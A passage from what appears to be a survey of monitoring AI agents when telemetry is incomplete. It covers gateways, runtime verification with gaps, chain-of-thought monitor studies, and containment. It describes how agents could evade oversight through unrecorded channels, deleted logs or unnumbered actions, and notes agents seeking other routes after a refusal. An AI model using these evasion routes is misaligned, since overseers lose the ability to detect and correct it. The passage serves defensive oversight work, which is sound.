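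A tool gateway gives a complete record only if the agent can't avoid it. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a design in which the tool servers accept connections only from the gateway, which has to prove its identity cryptographically. The gateway's log then covers every call to those tools without relying on a vendor's promise to use the gateway.

The payment service proposed earlier for the invoice agent works on the same principle. Because only the company holds the bank credential, it gets a record of every payment request without asking the vendor. If the vendor's server still had its own copy, the record would show only the payments that the agent sent through the service.

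An outbound network proxy covers more kinds of activity in less detail. In a case OpenAI disclosed, an agent uploaded data to a public text-sharing site. A proxy log would have shown the connection to the site even if the agent had used its own script, but the contents would normally be encrypted. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites studies in which observers used patterns in encrypted traffic to infer the topic of a prompt, the model in use or even which agent was running, though such inferences are only probabilistic. Encrypted Client Hello, a newer privacy feature, hides the name of the site a program is contacting from observers on the network. A company that runs its own proxy can decrypt the traffic if it also controls the agent's machine, but then it has to protect everything it decrypts.

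A credential issuer gives out the passwords, keys or tokens that an agent uses to prove who it is. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) describes a gateway where each agent carries a signed token that records its role. The gateway shows the agent only the tools its role permits, then checks the role again when the agent calls one. The second check matters because an injected instruction could name a tool the agent was never shown.

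The issuer's log is more informative if credentials expire quickly. An agent with a ten-minute token has to keep requesting a new one, and the log records the time and purpose of each request. An agent with a key that lasts a year might appear in the log only once. If the vendor uses the same key for several agents, neither the issuer nor the services that accept the key can tell them apart.

Service logs are closest to the harm. The bank's list shows where the money went, however the agent sent the order and even if its own records are wrong. The supplier database can log which records the agent read. For the hidden-text attack, these logs would show the lookup, the payment and the account number, but not the invoice containing the hidden text. The company would have to find the invoice in the mailbox, which it also controls.

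The owner of a service decides what to log and how long to keep the logs. A bank will give a business customer its payment history, but other services may provide only a monthly total or charge extra for detailed logs. A company should find out which records it can get from a service before it lets an agent use that service.

### Endpoint detection for agents

Companies already install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It records files, programs and connections, flags suspicious activity, and helps security teams investigate and contain attacks. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for agents and other software built on language models. They think failures are inevitable and that companies should prepare to detect and handle them instead of relying only on training,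 testing and filters.

The proposal divides an application's work into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the final answer. For each of fourteen kinds of threat, it lists what to record and at which stages. To catch misuse of a payment tool, for example, a company would log the tool's arguments and look for amounts far outside the usual range. It would also look for identity mismatches, which are signs of the confused-deputy problem described earlier. After an alert, the security team would rank its severity, trace the cause back through the stages, and contain the damage by disabling a tool or restoring an earlier model.

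An outsider could collect some of these records. Gateways can log payment arguments and spikes in traffic, and a credential issuer can reveal an identity mismatch if it records both the agent and the person the agent is acting for. Many others, such as changes to memory and the documents an agent retrieved, have to come from inside the application. Zhang and colleagues concede that rigorous logging is infeasible for an overseer with only black-box access, who can send inputs and see outputs but nothing in between. They call on cloud providers to offer a limited view of the inner stages. Their position paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how many attacks the full set of records would catch.

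Uber has built a similar working system, described in *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026). A sensor on employees' laptops reads the files where coding agents such as Cursor, Cline and Claude Code save their sessions, and reconstructs the user's prompts, the agent's visible reasoning and its tool calls. When the paper was written, the system had reached more than 7,200 computers and was processing over 10,000 sessions a day. A language model screens every session, and a more capable one investigates the suspicious ones, looking up the tools' source code, known attacks and company policies.

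The sensor isn't fully independent of the agent. It needs no help from the agents' developers, but it has nothing to read if an agent saves no session files. It also runs once an hour, which leaves time for an agent or an attacker to alter a file before the sensor reads it. Ordinary EDR software would still record the files and connections, though not the prompt behind them.

Li and colleagues considered using gateways instead, but decided that they missed too much context, such as the original request and the software installed on the computer, and didn't work with streamed responses. *Mandato*, however, claims that to use one, a company only has to change the address the agent connects to. Both could be right, because a gateway that checks permissions needs less context than one that has to detect malicious coding sessions.

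Unlike AgentSight and AgentLoupe, Uber's system has some measured error rates. On a benchmark of 302 tasks that Li and colleagues built, it caught 28 of 42 attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms on the 260 honest tasks. It did worst on abuse of permissions, where it caught one attack in five. The initial screening seems to cause a good share of the misses, although it is meant to send anything doubtful on for full investigation. When the researchers removed the screening and investigated every task fully, the system caught about 80% of attacks, but it raised two false alarms and costs rose by 29%.

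In actual use, analysts at Uber judged 49% of the alerts to be false positives, 17% to be real detections of harmless activity, mostly tests by Uber's own security staff, and 34% to be genuine problems. Li and colleagues note that many of the false positives were cautious alerts about long, complicated sessions, and that the benchmark wasn't meant to reflect how often attacks happen. That is fair, but it also means a company shouldn't expect zero false alarms just because the benchmark had none. No one knows how many attacks the system missed on employees' laptops, since an attack that raises no alert doesn't get reviewed.

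Most of the genuine problems were passwords and keys that employees had accidentally shared with outside services through their agents. By the time an alert arrived, the password or key had often left the company. Uber therefore added a check inside Cursor and Claude Code that scans each prompt before the agent sends it. The check flagged 212 suspected credentials, of which 206 were real. It looks for simple text patterns, so it can detect passwords but wouldn't detect a fraudulent payment request.

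### The cost of reading prompts

Captured prompts raise the same privacy problem as full traces, and they can be more personal. An employee's coding assistant may receive complaints about a manager along with the code. According to the AgentSight documentation, users should treat the tool's logs as sensitive because they can include prompts, responses, file paths and request headers. Headers are a particular risk because programs often put their access keys there. A monitoring system that collects all this becomes an attractive target for attackers and may hold more secrets than the agent it monitors.

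Uber removes passwords and keys from the stored records where it can, encrypts the records in transit and allows only security staff to read them. Its legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before it went into use. Uber keeps the records for 13 months, which helps with attacks that take months to show but is also a long time to keep what employees said to their assistants.

Agent-Warden avoids most of this by never collecting prompts, although filenames and program names can be revealing too. Without prompts, an overseer loses the best evidence for telling an honest mistake from a hijacked agent. The company with the invoice agent could still compare every payment with the supplier database. This wouldn't work as well for a coding agent, because its legitimate programs can look like malicious ones when the overseer sees only files and connections.

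## What can be concluded from an incomplete record?

With a complete record of its invoice agent's work, the company can tell whether the agent broke a given rule, but if parts of the record are missing, it may not be able to. How often this happens depends on the rule and on which parts are missing.

### One rule, three records

The finance team has to approve any payment over $10,000. Suppose invoice 17 is for $14,000, so its payment must follow an approval.

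| Record | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Receive 17, approve 17, pay 17 | Kept | The approval came before the payment |
| Receive 17, pay 17 | Broken | The record is complete and has no approval |
| Receive 17, *gap*, pay 17 | Inconclusive | The approval may have happened during the gap |

The last two records contain the same events and get different verdicts only because the overseer knows one of them has a gap. If nobody had marked the gap, the overseer would have reported a violation that may not have happened.

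The position of the gap also matters. If it comes after an unapproved payment, the verdict is still "broken", because a later approval doesn't repair the mistake. If it comes between the approval and the payment, the verdict is still "kept", unless the finance team can withdraw an approval. But with a gap anywhere, the overseer can't say that every large payment followed an approval, since the gap may contain another payment.

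For other rules, missing records can hide a violation. Suppose the agent must never pay an account outside the supplier database. One record of such a payment proves a violation, no matter what else is missing, but proving that the agent kept the rule requires a full list of payments. Under the approval rule, by contrast, missing records can make it look as if the agent broke the rule when it didn't.

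### How monitors handle lost events

Runtime verification means checking a running program's events against a precisely stated rule. It is much older than today's AI agents and works on any program that reports events. The monitor, which does the checking, usually turns the rule into a small state machine. If the rule is that an invoice must be approved before it is paid, the machine for invoice 17 starts in the state "not approved" and moves to "approved" when an approval arrives. If a payment arrives first, it moves to "violated".

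A lost event leaves the monitor's state machine in the wrong state. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns that a monitor that treats a stream with lost events as complete can miss real violations and report false ones. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes a simple remedy from earlier work, in which the monitor answers "?" when it reaches a lost event and then continues with the events that follow.

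A monitor can do better by tracking everything that could have happened. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) represents a gap as the set of all event sequences that might fill it. If all of these sequences lead to the same verdict, the monitor can give that verdict with certainty. The method also handles imprecise values. If a damaged log shows only that a payment was between $2,000 and $3,000, and approval is required only for larger payments, the monitor can still conclude that this one needed no approval.

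An incomplete record can still show that a rule was kept, even when the case looks doubtful. In *Monitoring with uncertainty*, Bartocci and Grosu (2013) use the rule that every event *a* must eventually be followed by a *c*, and the record *a b b c – b c*, where the dash is a gap. They write that nobody can be sure the rule held. But the record ends with a *c*, so every *a*, including any in the gap, was followed by a *c*, and the verdict should be "kept".

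Gaps can also come from conflicting logs. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) combines the records of several observers by keeping the events they agree on and replacing the rest with gaps. Suppose the vendor's log contains an approval for invoice 17 and the finance team's own system doesn't. The approval becomes a gap, and the verdict is inconclusive. That is reasonable if the two logs are equally reliable, but the finance team's system is much better evidence of what the team approved, so the company should probably trust it over the vendor's log.

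A fact may be unknown because the log entry is missing or because a person has to judge it. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) marks each fact as true, false or unknown, and handles both kinds of unknown in the same way. Its algorithm checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns a "residual policy" containing only what remains to be checked.

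Suppose the company's policy requires a purchase order, an approval and goods of acceptable quality. The log already contains the purchase order, but the approvals log doesn't arrive until Friday, and somebody has to inspect the goods. The algorithm would remove the purchase order condition and return the other two as a residual policy. If Friday's log shows the approval, running the algorithm again would leave only the condition about quality. Garg and colleagues prove that any later version of the log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the residual one.

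The method was applied to the 84 clauses on sending patient information in HIPAA, the US health privacy rule. A computer could check every condition in an estimated 17 of the clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. The method mainly suits audits after the event, so it can show that a payment was improper but won't usually stop it.

### Why a monitor sometimes has to answer "unknown"

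A cleverer monitor can't always avoid the inconclusive verdict. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, prove this for rules that depend on events from at least two places, when an attacker can block reports and delays have no fixed limit. They show that no monitor can have all three of these properties:

- It is sound, so it never gives a false all-clear or a false alarm.
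- It is decisive, so it never answers "unknown".
- It is available, so it always answers by its deadline.

The proof compares two situations that the monitor cannot tell apart. Suppose two payment agents share a daily limit of $20,000, and one reports paying $12,000. In the first situation, the other agent pays $9,000 and an attacker blocks its report. In the second, the other agent pays nothing and has nothing to report. The monitor receives only the $12,000 report in both situations, so it must give the same answer in both. The limit is broken in the first, where payments total $21,000, and kept in the second, so an answer of "kept" or "broken" would be wrong in one of them.

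Kekatos and colleagues are most concerned about what they call a silent false all-clear, in which the monitor reports that its evidence is complete and that nothing went wrong, although something did. To avoid this, the monitor must detect missing evidence. If each source numbers its events and the monitor has received 41 and 43, event 42 exists but hasn't arrived. Numbering alone doesn't reveal when a source's last event is lost, so each source also sends a short summary at regular intervals with its highest event number so far. If the summary doesn't arrive, the monitor treats the source as silent.

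When telemetry is missing, the monitor dates its verdict to the last moment for which its records are complete. If a source stops reporting at 14:06, "No violation up to 14:05" can still be correct at 14:10. That verdict becomes less useful the longer the outage lasts.

The researchers tested this on a swarm of four surveillance robots, using a language model to plan the missions. The rules applied to the swarm as a whole, and one allowed robots to enter a sensitive zone only after authorisation. The test runs included one lost message and one jammed robot, and there were nine occasions when a monitor should have reported a violation. Monitors that checked each robot separately gave a false all-clear on all nine, because each robot was complying on its own. A central monitor that used whatever evidence arrived gave three false all-clears, and the researchers' protocol gave none.

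In another test, the summaries took up only 24 of the 364 bytes each robot sent per interval. Leaving them out produced 25 false all-clears in 72 checks. With the summaries there were no false all-clears in 69 checks, but the monitor answered "unknown" in 26 of them. The test runs deliberately included faults, so a healthy system should get fewer unknowns.

A robot can also go silent for an innocent reason, such as having left the swarm. The monitor gave 24 false all-clears when it treated silent robots as having left, and when it treated them as still present, it left 27 checks unresolved that it could have settled. Recording departures in the same numbered stream as other events removed both problems. A company could do the equivalent by keeping a numbered record of when it starts and retires each agent.

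The guarantee depends on sources reporting their activity honestly. A compromised agent could make a payment without giving it a number, and the sequence would still look complete. The company should therefore have the numbers assigned by something the agent doesn't control, such as the payment service.

### Filling gaps with a statistical model

An "unknown" verdict doesn't distinguish a gap that is almost certainly harmless from one that probably isn't. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) instead estimates the probability that the rule held. In its Mars rover example, the rule is that every command sent to an instrument must eventually succeed without failing first.

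They use a hidden Markov model, which describes a system as moving between states that an observer can't see. Each state has fixed probabilities of producing particular events and of leading to particular other states. The method works like this:

1. It learns the probabilities from complete records.
2. As events arrive, it updates its estimate of the state the system is in.
3. At a gap, it considers every event that could have happened and weights each by its probability.
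4. It runs the rule's state machine alongside the model, which gives a probability that the rule held.

In the paper's sample model, once the rover passes a command to an instrument, there is a 93% chance that the instrument reports an outcome, and 97% of outcomes are successes. If exactly one event is then missing, the probability that it was a success is

0.93 × 0.97 ≈ 0.90

Later events can improve the estimate. If the next recorded event is a new command, in this model the missing event must have been an outcome, and the probability of success rises to 0.97.

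Stoller and colleagues generated 200 records with a simulator and used half of them to set the model's probabilities. They removed 47% of the events from the other half, grouped these records by the estimated probability that the rule held, and compared each group's average estimate with the share of records in which the rule actually held. The average difference was 0.02, compared with 0.31 for a monitor that ignored the gaps.

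The test conditions were favourable, because the method had the location of every gap and the number of events in it, and the researchers used the original records to work out which command each gap belonged to. The method can also be slow. Bartocci and Grosu report that the calculations often take more than ten times as long as monitoring the events themselves, though later versions reduce this by calculating results in advance or approximating them. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) argues that such methods don't give a conservative estimate of risk, so the true risk could be higher than the estimate.

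A bigger difficulty for agents is that an attacker may delete exactly the entries that would reveal the attack. The gaps that Stoller and colleagues dealt with appear when a monitor switches itself off to save computing time, regardless of whether the rover is misbehaving. If a model is trained on a year of honest payments, in which an approval came before nearly every large one, it would fill the gap before invoice 17 with an approval, leading to the conclusion that the agent had probably kept the rule.

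### What a quiet monitor is worth

Overseers worry about many things that no exact rule describes, such as an agent working towards the wrong goal. A monitor for such behaviour usually has to judge whether to raise an alarm. The company can calculate how much the absence of an alarm should reassure it.

Suppose the company's records capture 60% of harmful events, and the monitor recognises 90% of those it sees. The probability of catching a single harmful event is

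0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

Suppose a hijacked agent does three harmful things. If the records lose events at random, the monitor has three separate chances, and the probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.54)³ ≈ 0.90

If the loss is systematic, all three events may happen on a channel that the company never records. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the agent does its harm on a recorded channel and a 40% chance that it uses an unrecorded one. The monitor can catch something only in the first case, so the probability is

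0.6 × (1 − 0.1³) ≈ 0.60

| Harmful events | Random loss | One channel always unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 10 | More than 0.99 | 0.60 |

With an unseen channel, there is a 40% chance that even persistent misbehaviour never comes to light.

To estimate the chance that a run was compromised when the monitor raised no alarm, the company also needs a prior, which is its estimate of the chance of compromise before looking at the monitor. Suppose the prior is 2%, each compromised run contains one harmful event, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of honest runs. In 10,000 runs, 200 would be compromised and 9,800 honest.

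| Record | Compromised and quiet | Honest and quiet | Chance that a quiet run is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of harmful events | 92 | 9,702 | 92 / 9,794 ≈ 0.94% |
| All harmful events | 20 | 9,702 | 20 / 9,722 ≈ 0.21% |

Silence from a monitor with the partial record roughly halves the company's estimate of the chance that a run is compromised, from 2% to 0.94%. With a full record, silence would cut it by about nine tenths. An alarm is informative even with the partial record. The monitor would raise 108 true alarms and 98 false ones, so a run with an alarm has about a 52% chance of being compromised.

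If one channel is never recorded, a long silence doesn't help much more than a short one. It can rule out compromise on the recorded channels, but not the 40% of cases on the unrecorded channel, so the estimated probability of compromise never falls below about 0.8%.

The company will rarely know what share of harmful events its records capture. If the share were 30% rather than 60%, a quiet run would have about a 1.5% chance of being compromised, not much below the original 2%. Calculating this chance for a range of capture rates would be safer than relying on one.

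The calculation also assumes that gaps are equally common in honest and compromised runs. If attackers tend to delete logs, a gap is evidence of compromise. Suppose logs disappear in 1% of honest runs and 20% of compromised ones. With a 2% prior probability of compromise, a run with missing logs has a 29% chance of being compromised, even if no monitor saw anything wrong.

### Monitors that can read the agent's reasoning

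The 90% in these calculations is invented, but researchers have measured how well real monitors perform and how much it helps them to read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions.

*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (METR, January 2026) gave each agent an ordinary software task and a side task to do without alerting a monitor. There were six main tasks and nine side tasks. The side tasks ranged from copying a line of text into a file to installing software with a known security flaw. The monitor was another language model, which was told only about the main task and estimated the probability that the agent was doing something else. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 5% of honest runs triggered it.

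When the agent was OpenAI's GPT-5, monitors that saw only its outputs and actions caught 52% of the runs in which it completed the side task. Monitors that also saw its reasoning caught 80%. The study's opening summary gives an increase of more than 50 percentage points, but the increase in these figures is 28 points.

Seeing the reasoning helped monitors less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with GPT-5. This may be because monitors already caught Sonnet 4.5 very often without it, or because they saw only a summary of Sonnet 4.5's reasoning but all of GPT-5's. The study can't separate these explanations. If the summary is the reason, an overseer who gets only summaries from the provider shouldn't expect the full benefit.

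With a 2% prior, the GPT-5 results would mean the following:

| What the monitor saw | Chance of a side task after silence | Chance of a side task after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs and actions | 1.0% | 18% |
| Reasoning as well | 0.4% | 25% |

Even when the monitor can read the agent's reasoning, three quarters of its alarms would be false, because honest runs are much more common. Both agents are more than a year old, the set of tasks was small, and nobody had trained the agents to hide side tasks. The figures are therefore better evidence that reading the reasoning helps a monitor than of how often a current monitor would succeed.

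Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, report a broader set of tests, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) announced that December. They compared three kinds of monitor. One saw only the agent's reasoning, one saw only its tool calls, their results and its final answer, and one saw everything. To score them, they multiplied the share of positive cases the monitor identified by the share of negative cases it correctly passed:

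score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that guessed at random would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flagged every run would score zero. The researchers chose this measure because it doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so they could compare models that misbehave at different rates. On this scale, METR's monitors would score about 0.49 with actions alone and 0.76 with the reasoning added.

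Guan and colleagues found that monitors did moderately well when they saw only an agent's actions, significantly better when they saw only its reasoning, and best when they saw everything. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also helped in many tests.

The advantage of reasoning in these tests comes partly from the questions used. Some were about whether a hint had influenced the model's answer or which theorem it had used, and actions often contain little evidence about such things. The payment order is better evidence than any amount of reasoning for checking whether the agent paid the wrong account, but the reasoning is likely to help more in working out whether the agent made an honest mistake or followed an attacker's instruction.

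*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in models that pass their internal calculations through the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only the actions did much worse than those that saw the reasoning. In several examples from one small model, more loops made the final answer shorter, and it no longer mentioned the cue that had influenced it, although the reasoning still did.

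However, a model's visible reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), is not always reliable evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that a monitor may miss the behaviour even when the model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning.

The company with the invoice agent sees less than any of these monitors. Even a monitor that sees "only actions" in these tests sees every tool call and its result, while the company sees only payment requests, database lookups and the bank's list. None of these studies removed part of the action record to measure how much worse the monitors would perform. Other researchers could now try this, because OpenAI has released most of its test data and the code for its scoring method (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

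### The Informational Viability Principle

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a rule for deciding whether to let an agent act when some of the risk is out of sight. They call it the Informational Viability Principle. For a proposed action *x*, the system allows the action only if

S(x) ≥ B̂(x) + ε

S(x) is the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly, given what the system has observed. B̂(x) is an estimated upper bound on the risk it hasn't observed, and ε is a safety margin. The unobserved risk has three terms:

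B̂(x) = U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x)

- U(x), uncertainty, is the risk that the agent's behaviour has drifted from its usual pattern. RiskGate, the authors' software for applying the principle, compares the recent mix of tool calls and transaction outcomes with a reference mix.
- SB(x), structural bias, is the risk that the system treats some groups unfairly. RiskGate tests whether it blocks one group's requests much more often than everybody else's.
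- RG(x), the reality gap, is the risk that an action looks harmless alone but is part of a harmful sequence. RiskGate looks for known patterns, such as repeated transfers just below an approval limit.

The paper gives no numerical example of the sum, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the invoice agent has a capacity of 0.80 and the margin is 0.10. For an ordinary payment, the three terms are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15, which add up to 0.30. The system allows the payment because 0.80 is more than 0.30 + 0.10. Now suppose the agent requests its fifth payment of the day to one supplier, and all five are just under the $10,000 limit. The reality gap rises from 0.15 to 0.60, which brings the total to 0.75. The system blocks the payment because 0.80 is less than 0.75 + 0.10.

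RiskGate doesn't calculate this sum either. It combines measures of drift, bias and stability into a weighted average, the Viability Index, which runs from −1 to 1, and uses a separate yes-or-no check for harmful sequences. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that the index isn't mathematically equal to S(x) − B̂(x). The principle is therefore more a way of organising several alarms than a formula a company could apply directly.

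The paper's main example is an attacker who attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination within half an hour. Only transfers of $5,000 or more need a second approval, so none of these does. After four transfers, the drift measure is 0.0018, far below its alarm level of 0.085, and the index stays healthy at about 0.91. The sequence check then blocks the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has gone. The check looks for a pattern that requires only three transfers, and the paper doesn't explain why the check doesn't act until the fifth.

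In the other example, an agent that screens loan applications gradually starts rejecting a minority group more often. RiskGate intervenes at application 300 because the difference in rejection rates has passed a set target. An ordinary statistical test would have raised an alarm about 108 applications later. The Viability Index is much less useful here. At application 300 it predicts trouble after about 1,219 more applications, but without the intervention the system would have broken its fairness limit after 181.

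Marín and Chaudhary call this kind of prediction conservative, but a warning that overestimates the time remaining is the opposite of conservative if the aim is safety. They also say that RiskGate is meant to err toward overestimating risk, yet when it learns where to set its drift alarms, the penalty is two points for a false alarm and only one for a missed anomaly.

### Can anyone estimate risk they can't see?

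All three terms in B̂(x) come from behaviour that RiskGate has recorded. They can reveal a risk that isn't visible in a single action, but not one that is missing from the record entirely. Suppose the invoice agent starts sending payments through a script that nobody monitors. Its recorded tool calls, its treatment of different suppliers and the sequence of recorded payments could all look the same as before. In the numerical case above, B̂(x) would then stay at 0.30 and RiskGate would keep allowing the agent to act.

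Marín and Chaudhary make a similar criticism of other systems. They argue that a system without continuous monitoring implicitly sets the unobserved risk to zero and so overestimates its safety margin. RiskGate does the same with any channel it doesn't record.

To estimate what is missing, a company needs either an assumption about how records disappear or a second source. It can scale up from a random sample, count the gaps in numbered events, or compare two independent records. Suppose the bank lists 1,000 payments in a month and the agent's traces contain 940 of them. The traces missed 6% of payments, and the company can check whether the 60 missing payments were unusual. But it learns nothing from this comparison about files the agent may have uploaded, because the bank has no record of those.

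The principle allows extra terms, so a company could add one for channels it doesn't record. It would have to estimate the term's size from the threat model and its own judgement, because it would have no data on those channels.

Marín and Chaudhary left empirical testing to later work, so RiskGate has no measured detection or false-alarm rates. They compared its design with eleven documented agent failures and judged that it covers two well, eight partially and one poorly. A more direct test would be to record everything an agent does, hide one channel from RiskGate, and have the agent cause harm through that channel. B̂(x) should rise if RiskGate can estimate unseen risk, but it probably wouldn't unless the harm also changed what the agent did on the channels RiskGate could still see.

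## What can an overseer do when the record stays incomplete?

No formula can estimate the risk on an unrecorded channel, but an overseer can still limit how much harm the agent could do there. For example, an invoice agent that can't specify a bank account can't send money to a stranger, even when its logs are missing. Rules that respond to the agent's behaviour can be more selective than limits like this, but they depend on records that may be missing.

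### Limits that don't need the agent's records

Permissions are most useful when they are narrow and expire quickly. *AAGATE* describes a platform with both features. Its agents send every web request, database query and file operation through one gateway, and only the gateway can connect to the outside world. For each action, a relay issues a short-lived credential valid only for that purpose, so a thief who copied one would have little time to use it and could do only one kind of thing with it.

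Old permissions can pile up if nothing removes them. Microsoft lists this among the remaining risks of its governance toolkit, which doesn't observe or revoke the credentials an agent keeps from one task to the next within a session. An agent that needed to change the supplier database for its first task might still be able to do so during its tenth.

Isolation means running an agent where it can't reach anything valuable, such as in a sandbox with no network connection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Isolation suits an agent that analyses files. An invoice agent has to receive email and request payments, so its owner can isolate it from most things but not from email and payments, where isolation matters most.

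A spending cap limits how much money the agent can pay out in a day, and a rate limit restricts how many actions it can take in a given period. Both need only a counter, which the agent shouldn't be able to change. One of the sample policies from Kaptein and colleagues limits the length of a run. The risk score rises with each step and reaches its maximum after a number of steps the company chooses. That would stop an agent stuck in a loop, but a fraudulent payment takes only a few steps, so the invoice agent also needs a limit on money.

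Reconciliation, such as comparing the vendor's list of payments with the bank's, limits how long a loss can go unnoticed, but doesn't prevent losses by itself. Comparing payment lists also can't reveal leaked files, since neither list includes them.

### Approval before irreversible acts

Microsoft recommends requiring explicit approval for destructive, financial and identity-sensitive actions. This needs little telemetry because the reviewer can see the proposed action. But *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may be elsewhere. A request to pay a regular supplier $9,400 looks ordinary unless the reviewer knows that the supplier's account number changed yesterday. The paper also cites work showing that software can carry out a different action from the one a person approved. A payment system should therefore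 tie each approval to an exact amount and account, and cancel the approval if either changes.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent also approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of those prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. In a more informative test that Anthropic ran, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier stopped 937 (89%), according to the software blog Hyrax. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

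Anthropic was making the case for automated review, so an outside replication would be useful. The decline over a session is still good evidence of approval fatigue, because it doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since testers who had seen few prompts still let through about five in six dangerous commands.

Many approval prompts don't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. All the reports concern damage that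 happened, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented it.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who wrote their own policies in advance blocked fewer unwanted actions than people using either of two other designs, although only the difference from a human-in-the-loop design remained significant after statistical correction. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the written policies, users had approved 133 when prompted, and 15 ran automatically. Only 26 of the 140 rules settled a decision beforehand, while the other 114 required the agent to ask. In this study, a rule of "never" for private data would have blocked every unwanted use of it without blocking anything the task required.

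A company should ban outright what the agent never needs to do, and require approval only in the few cases that need judgement. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that approval prompts should also show whether an action can be undone. It also notes that agents look for other ways to do a task after a refusal, as in the earlier example of "autonomy shopping".

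### Failing closed

Someone also has to decide what the system does when a check lacks the information it needs. A system that fails closed refuses the action, and one that fails open allows it. Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default where regulations require guarantees, and they recommend blocking the action when a check times out.

Software can easily allow actions that no rule covers. Microsoft's toolkit allows every action by default if nobody has loaded a policy file. A developer can also get around a rule that names a particular tool by registering the tool under a different name. The toolkit's strict mode blocks anything no rule permits, including tools with unrecognised names, but administrators have to turn it on.

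The drawback is that an outage also stops legitimate work, so an attacker who can cut off the records can stop the company's payments. For invoices this is probably an acceptable risk, because a company can usually repair the harm from a late payment more easily than it can recover a stolen one. It may be a bad choice for other agents. The MI9 paper by Wang and colleagues warns that abruptly stopping a trading agent could leave its owner exposed to losses on half-finished trades.

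### Policies that depend on the path so far

Ordinary access control asks whether a particular agent may use a particular tool. Kaptein and colleagues propose policies that also consider what the agent has already done. Each policy is a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, P is the path of steps it has completed, s* is its proposed next step, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the proposed step would break the policy.

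Suppose a company grades its data from 0 (public) to 4 (secret). One of the paper's sample policies calculates a score by dividing the highest grade the agent has read so far by the maximum grade. An attempt to send an external email would score 3/4 = 0.75 if the agent has read grade 3 data, and 0 if it has read only public data.

A "policy engine" combines the scores from all the policies:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

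For example, scores of 0.5 and 0.2 give v = 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Depending on v, the engine allows the step, blocks it and ends the task, or "steers" the agent by pausing for approval or adding guidance to its prompt.

A missing record can make a policy wrongly allow or wrongly block an action. If the record of the agent reading grade 3 data were missing, the engine would score the email 0 and let it go out. Another sample policy blocks a high-risk agent's external actions unless an approval appears in the path, so if the record of an approval were missing, the engine would block a legitimate action. A company that expects gaps should therefore write rules that require evidence of permission where it can, because a rule that requires evidence of wrongdoing to block an action will allow it when that evidence is missing.

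The combined score can also lead to too many blocked steps. If twenty policies each give a step a score of only 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, even though no single score indicates a high risk. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new policies in a log-only mode before enforcing them. They also acknowledge that the scores in their own company's software indicate severity, and that nobody has yet calibrated them against actual violations.

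All this requires the engine to intercept each step before it happens. Kaptein and colleagues say that when an agent runs on another company's servers and exposes only logs, an overseer can only check its steps after the fact. The invoice company can partly get around this because its payment service can intercept the payment requests. The service has all the earlier requests, so it could apply a rule about repeated payments to one supplier, but not a rule about what the agent had read.

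### MI9's graded containment

Blocking one action may not be enough if the agent keeps trying, and shutting the agent down may ruin work in progress. MI9, the framework introduced earlier for its telemetry, has four levels of containment between those extremes:

1. The agent keeps working, but MI9 collects more records and asks a person to check high-risk decisions.
2. The agent can finish its current task, but can't start a new plan or change its goals until somebody has reviewed it.
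3. The agent loses some of its tools or gets safer versions, such as read-only access.
4. The agent moves to a controlled environment where its tools return realistic but simulated responses.

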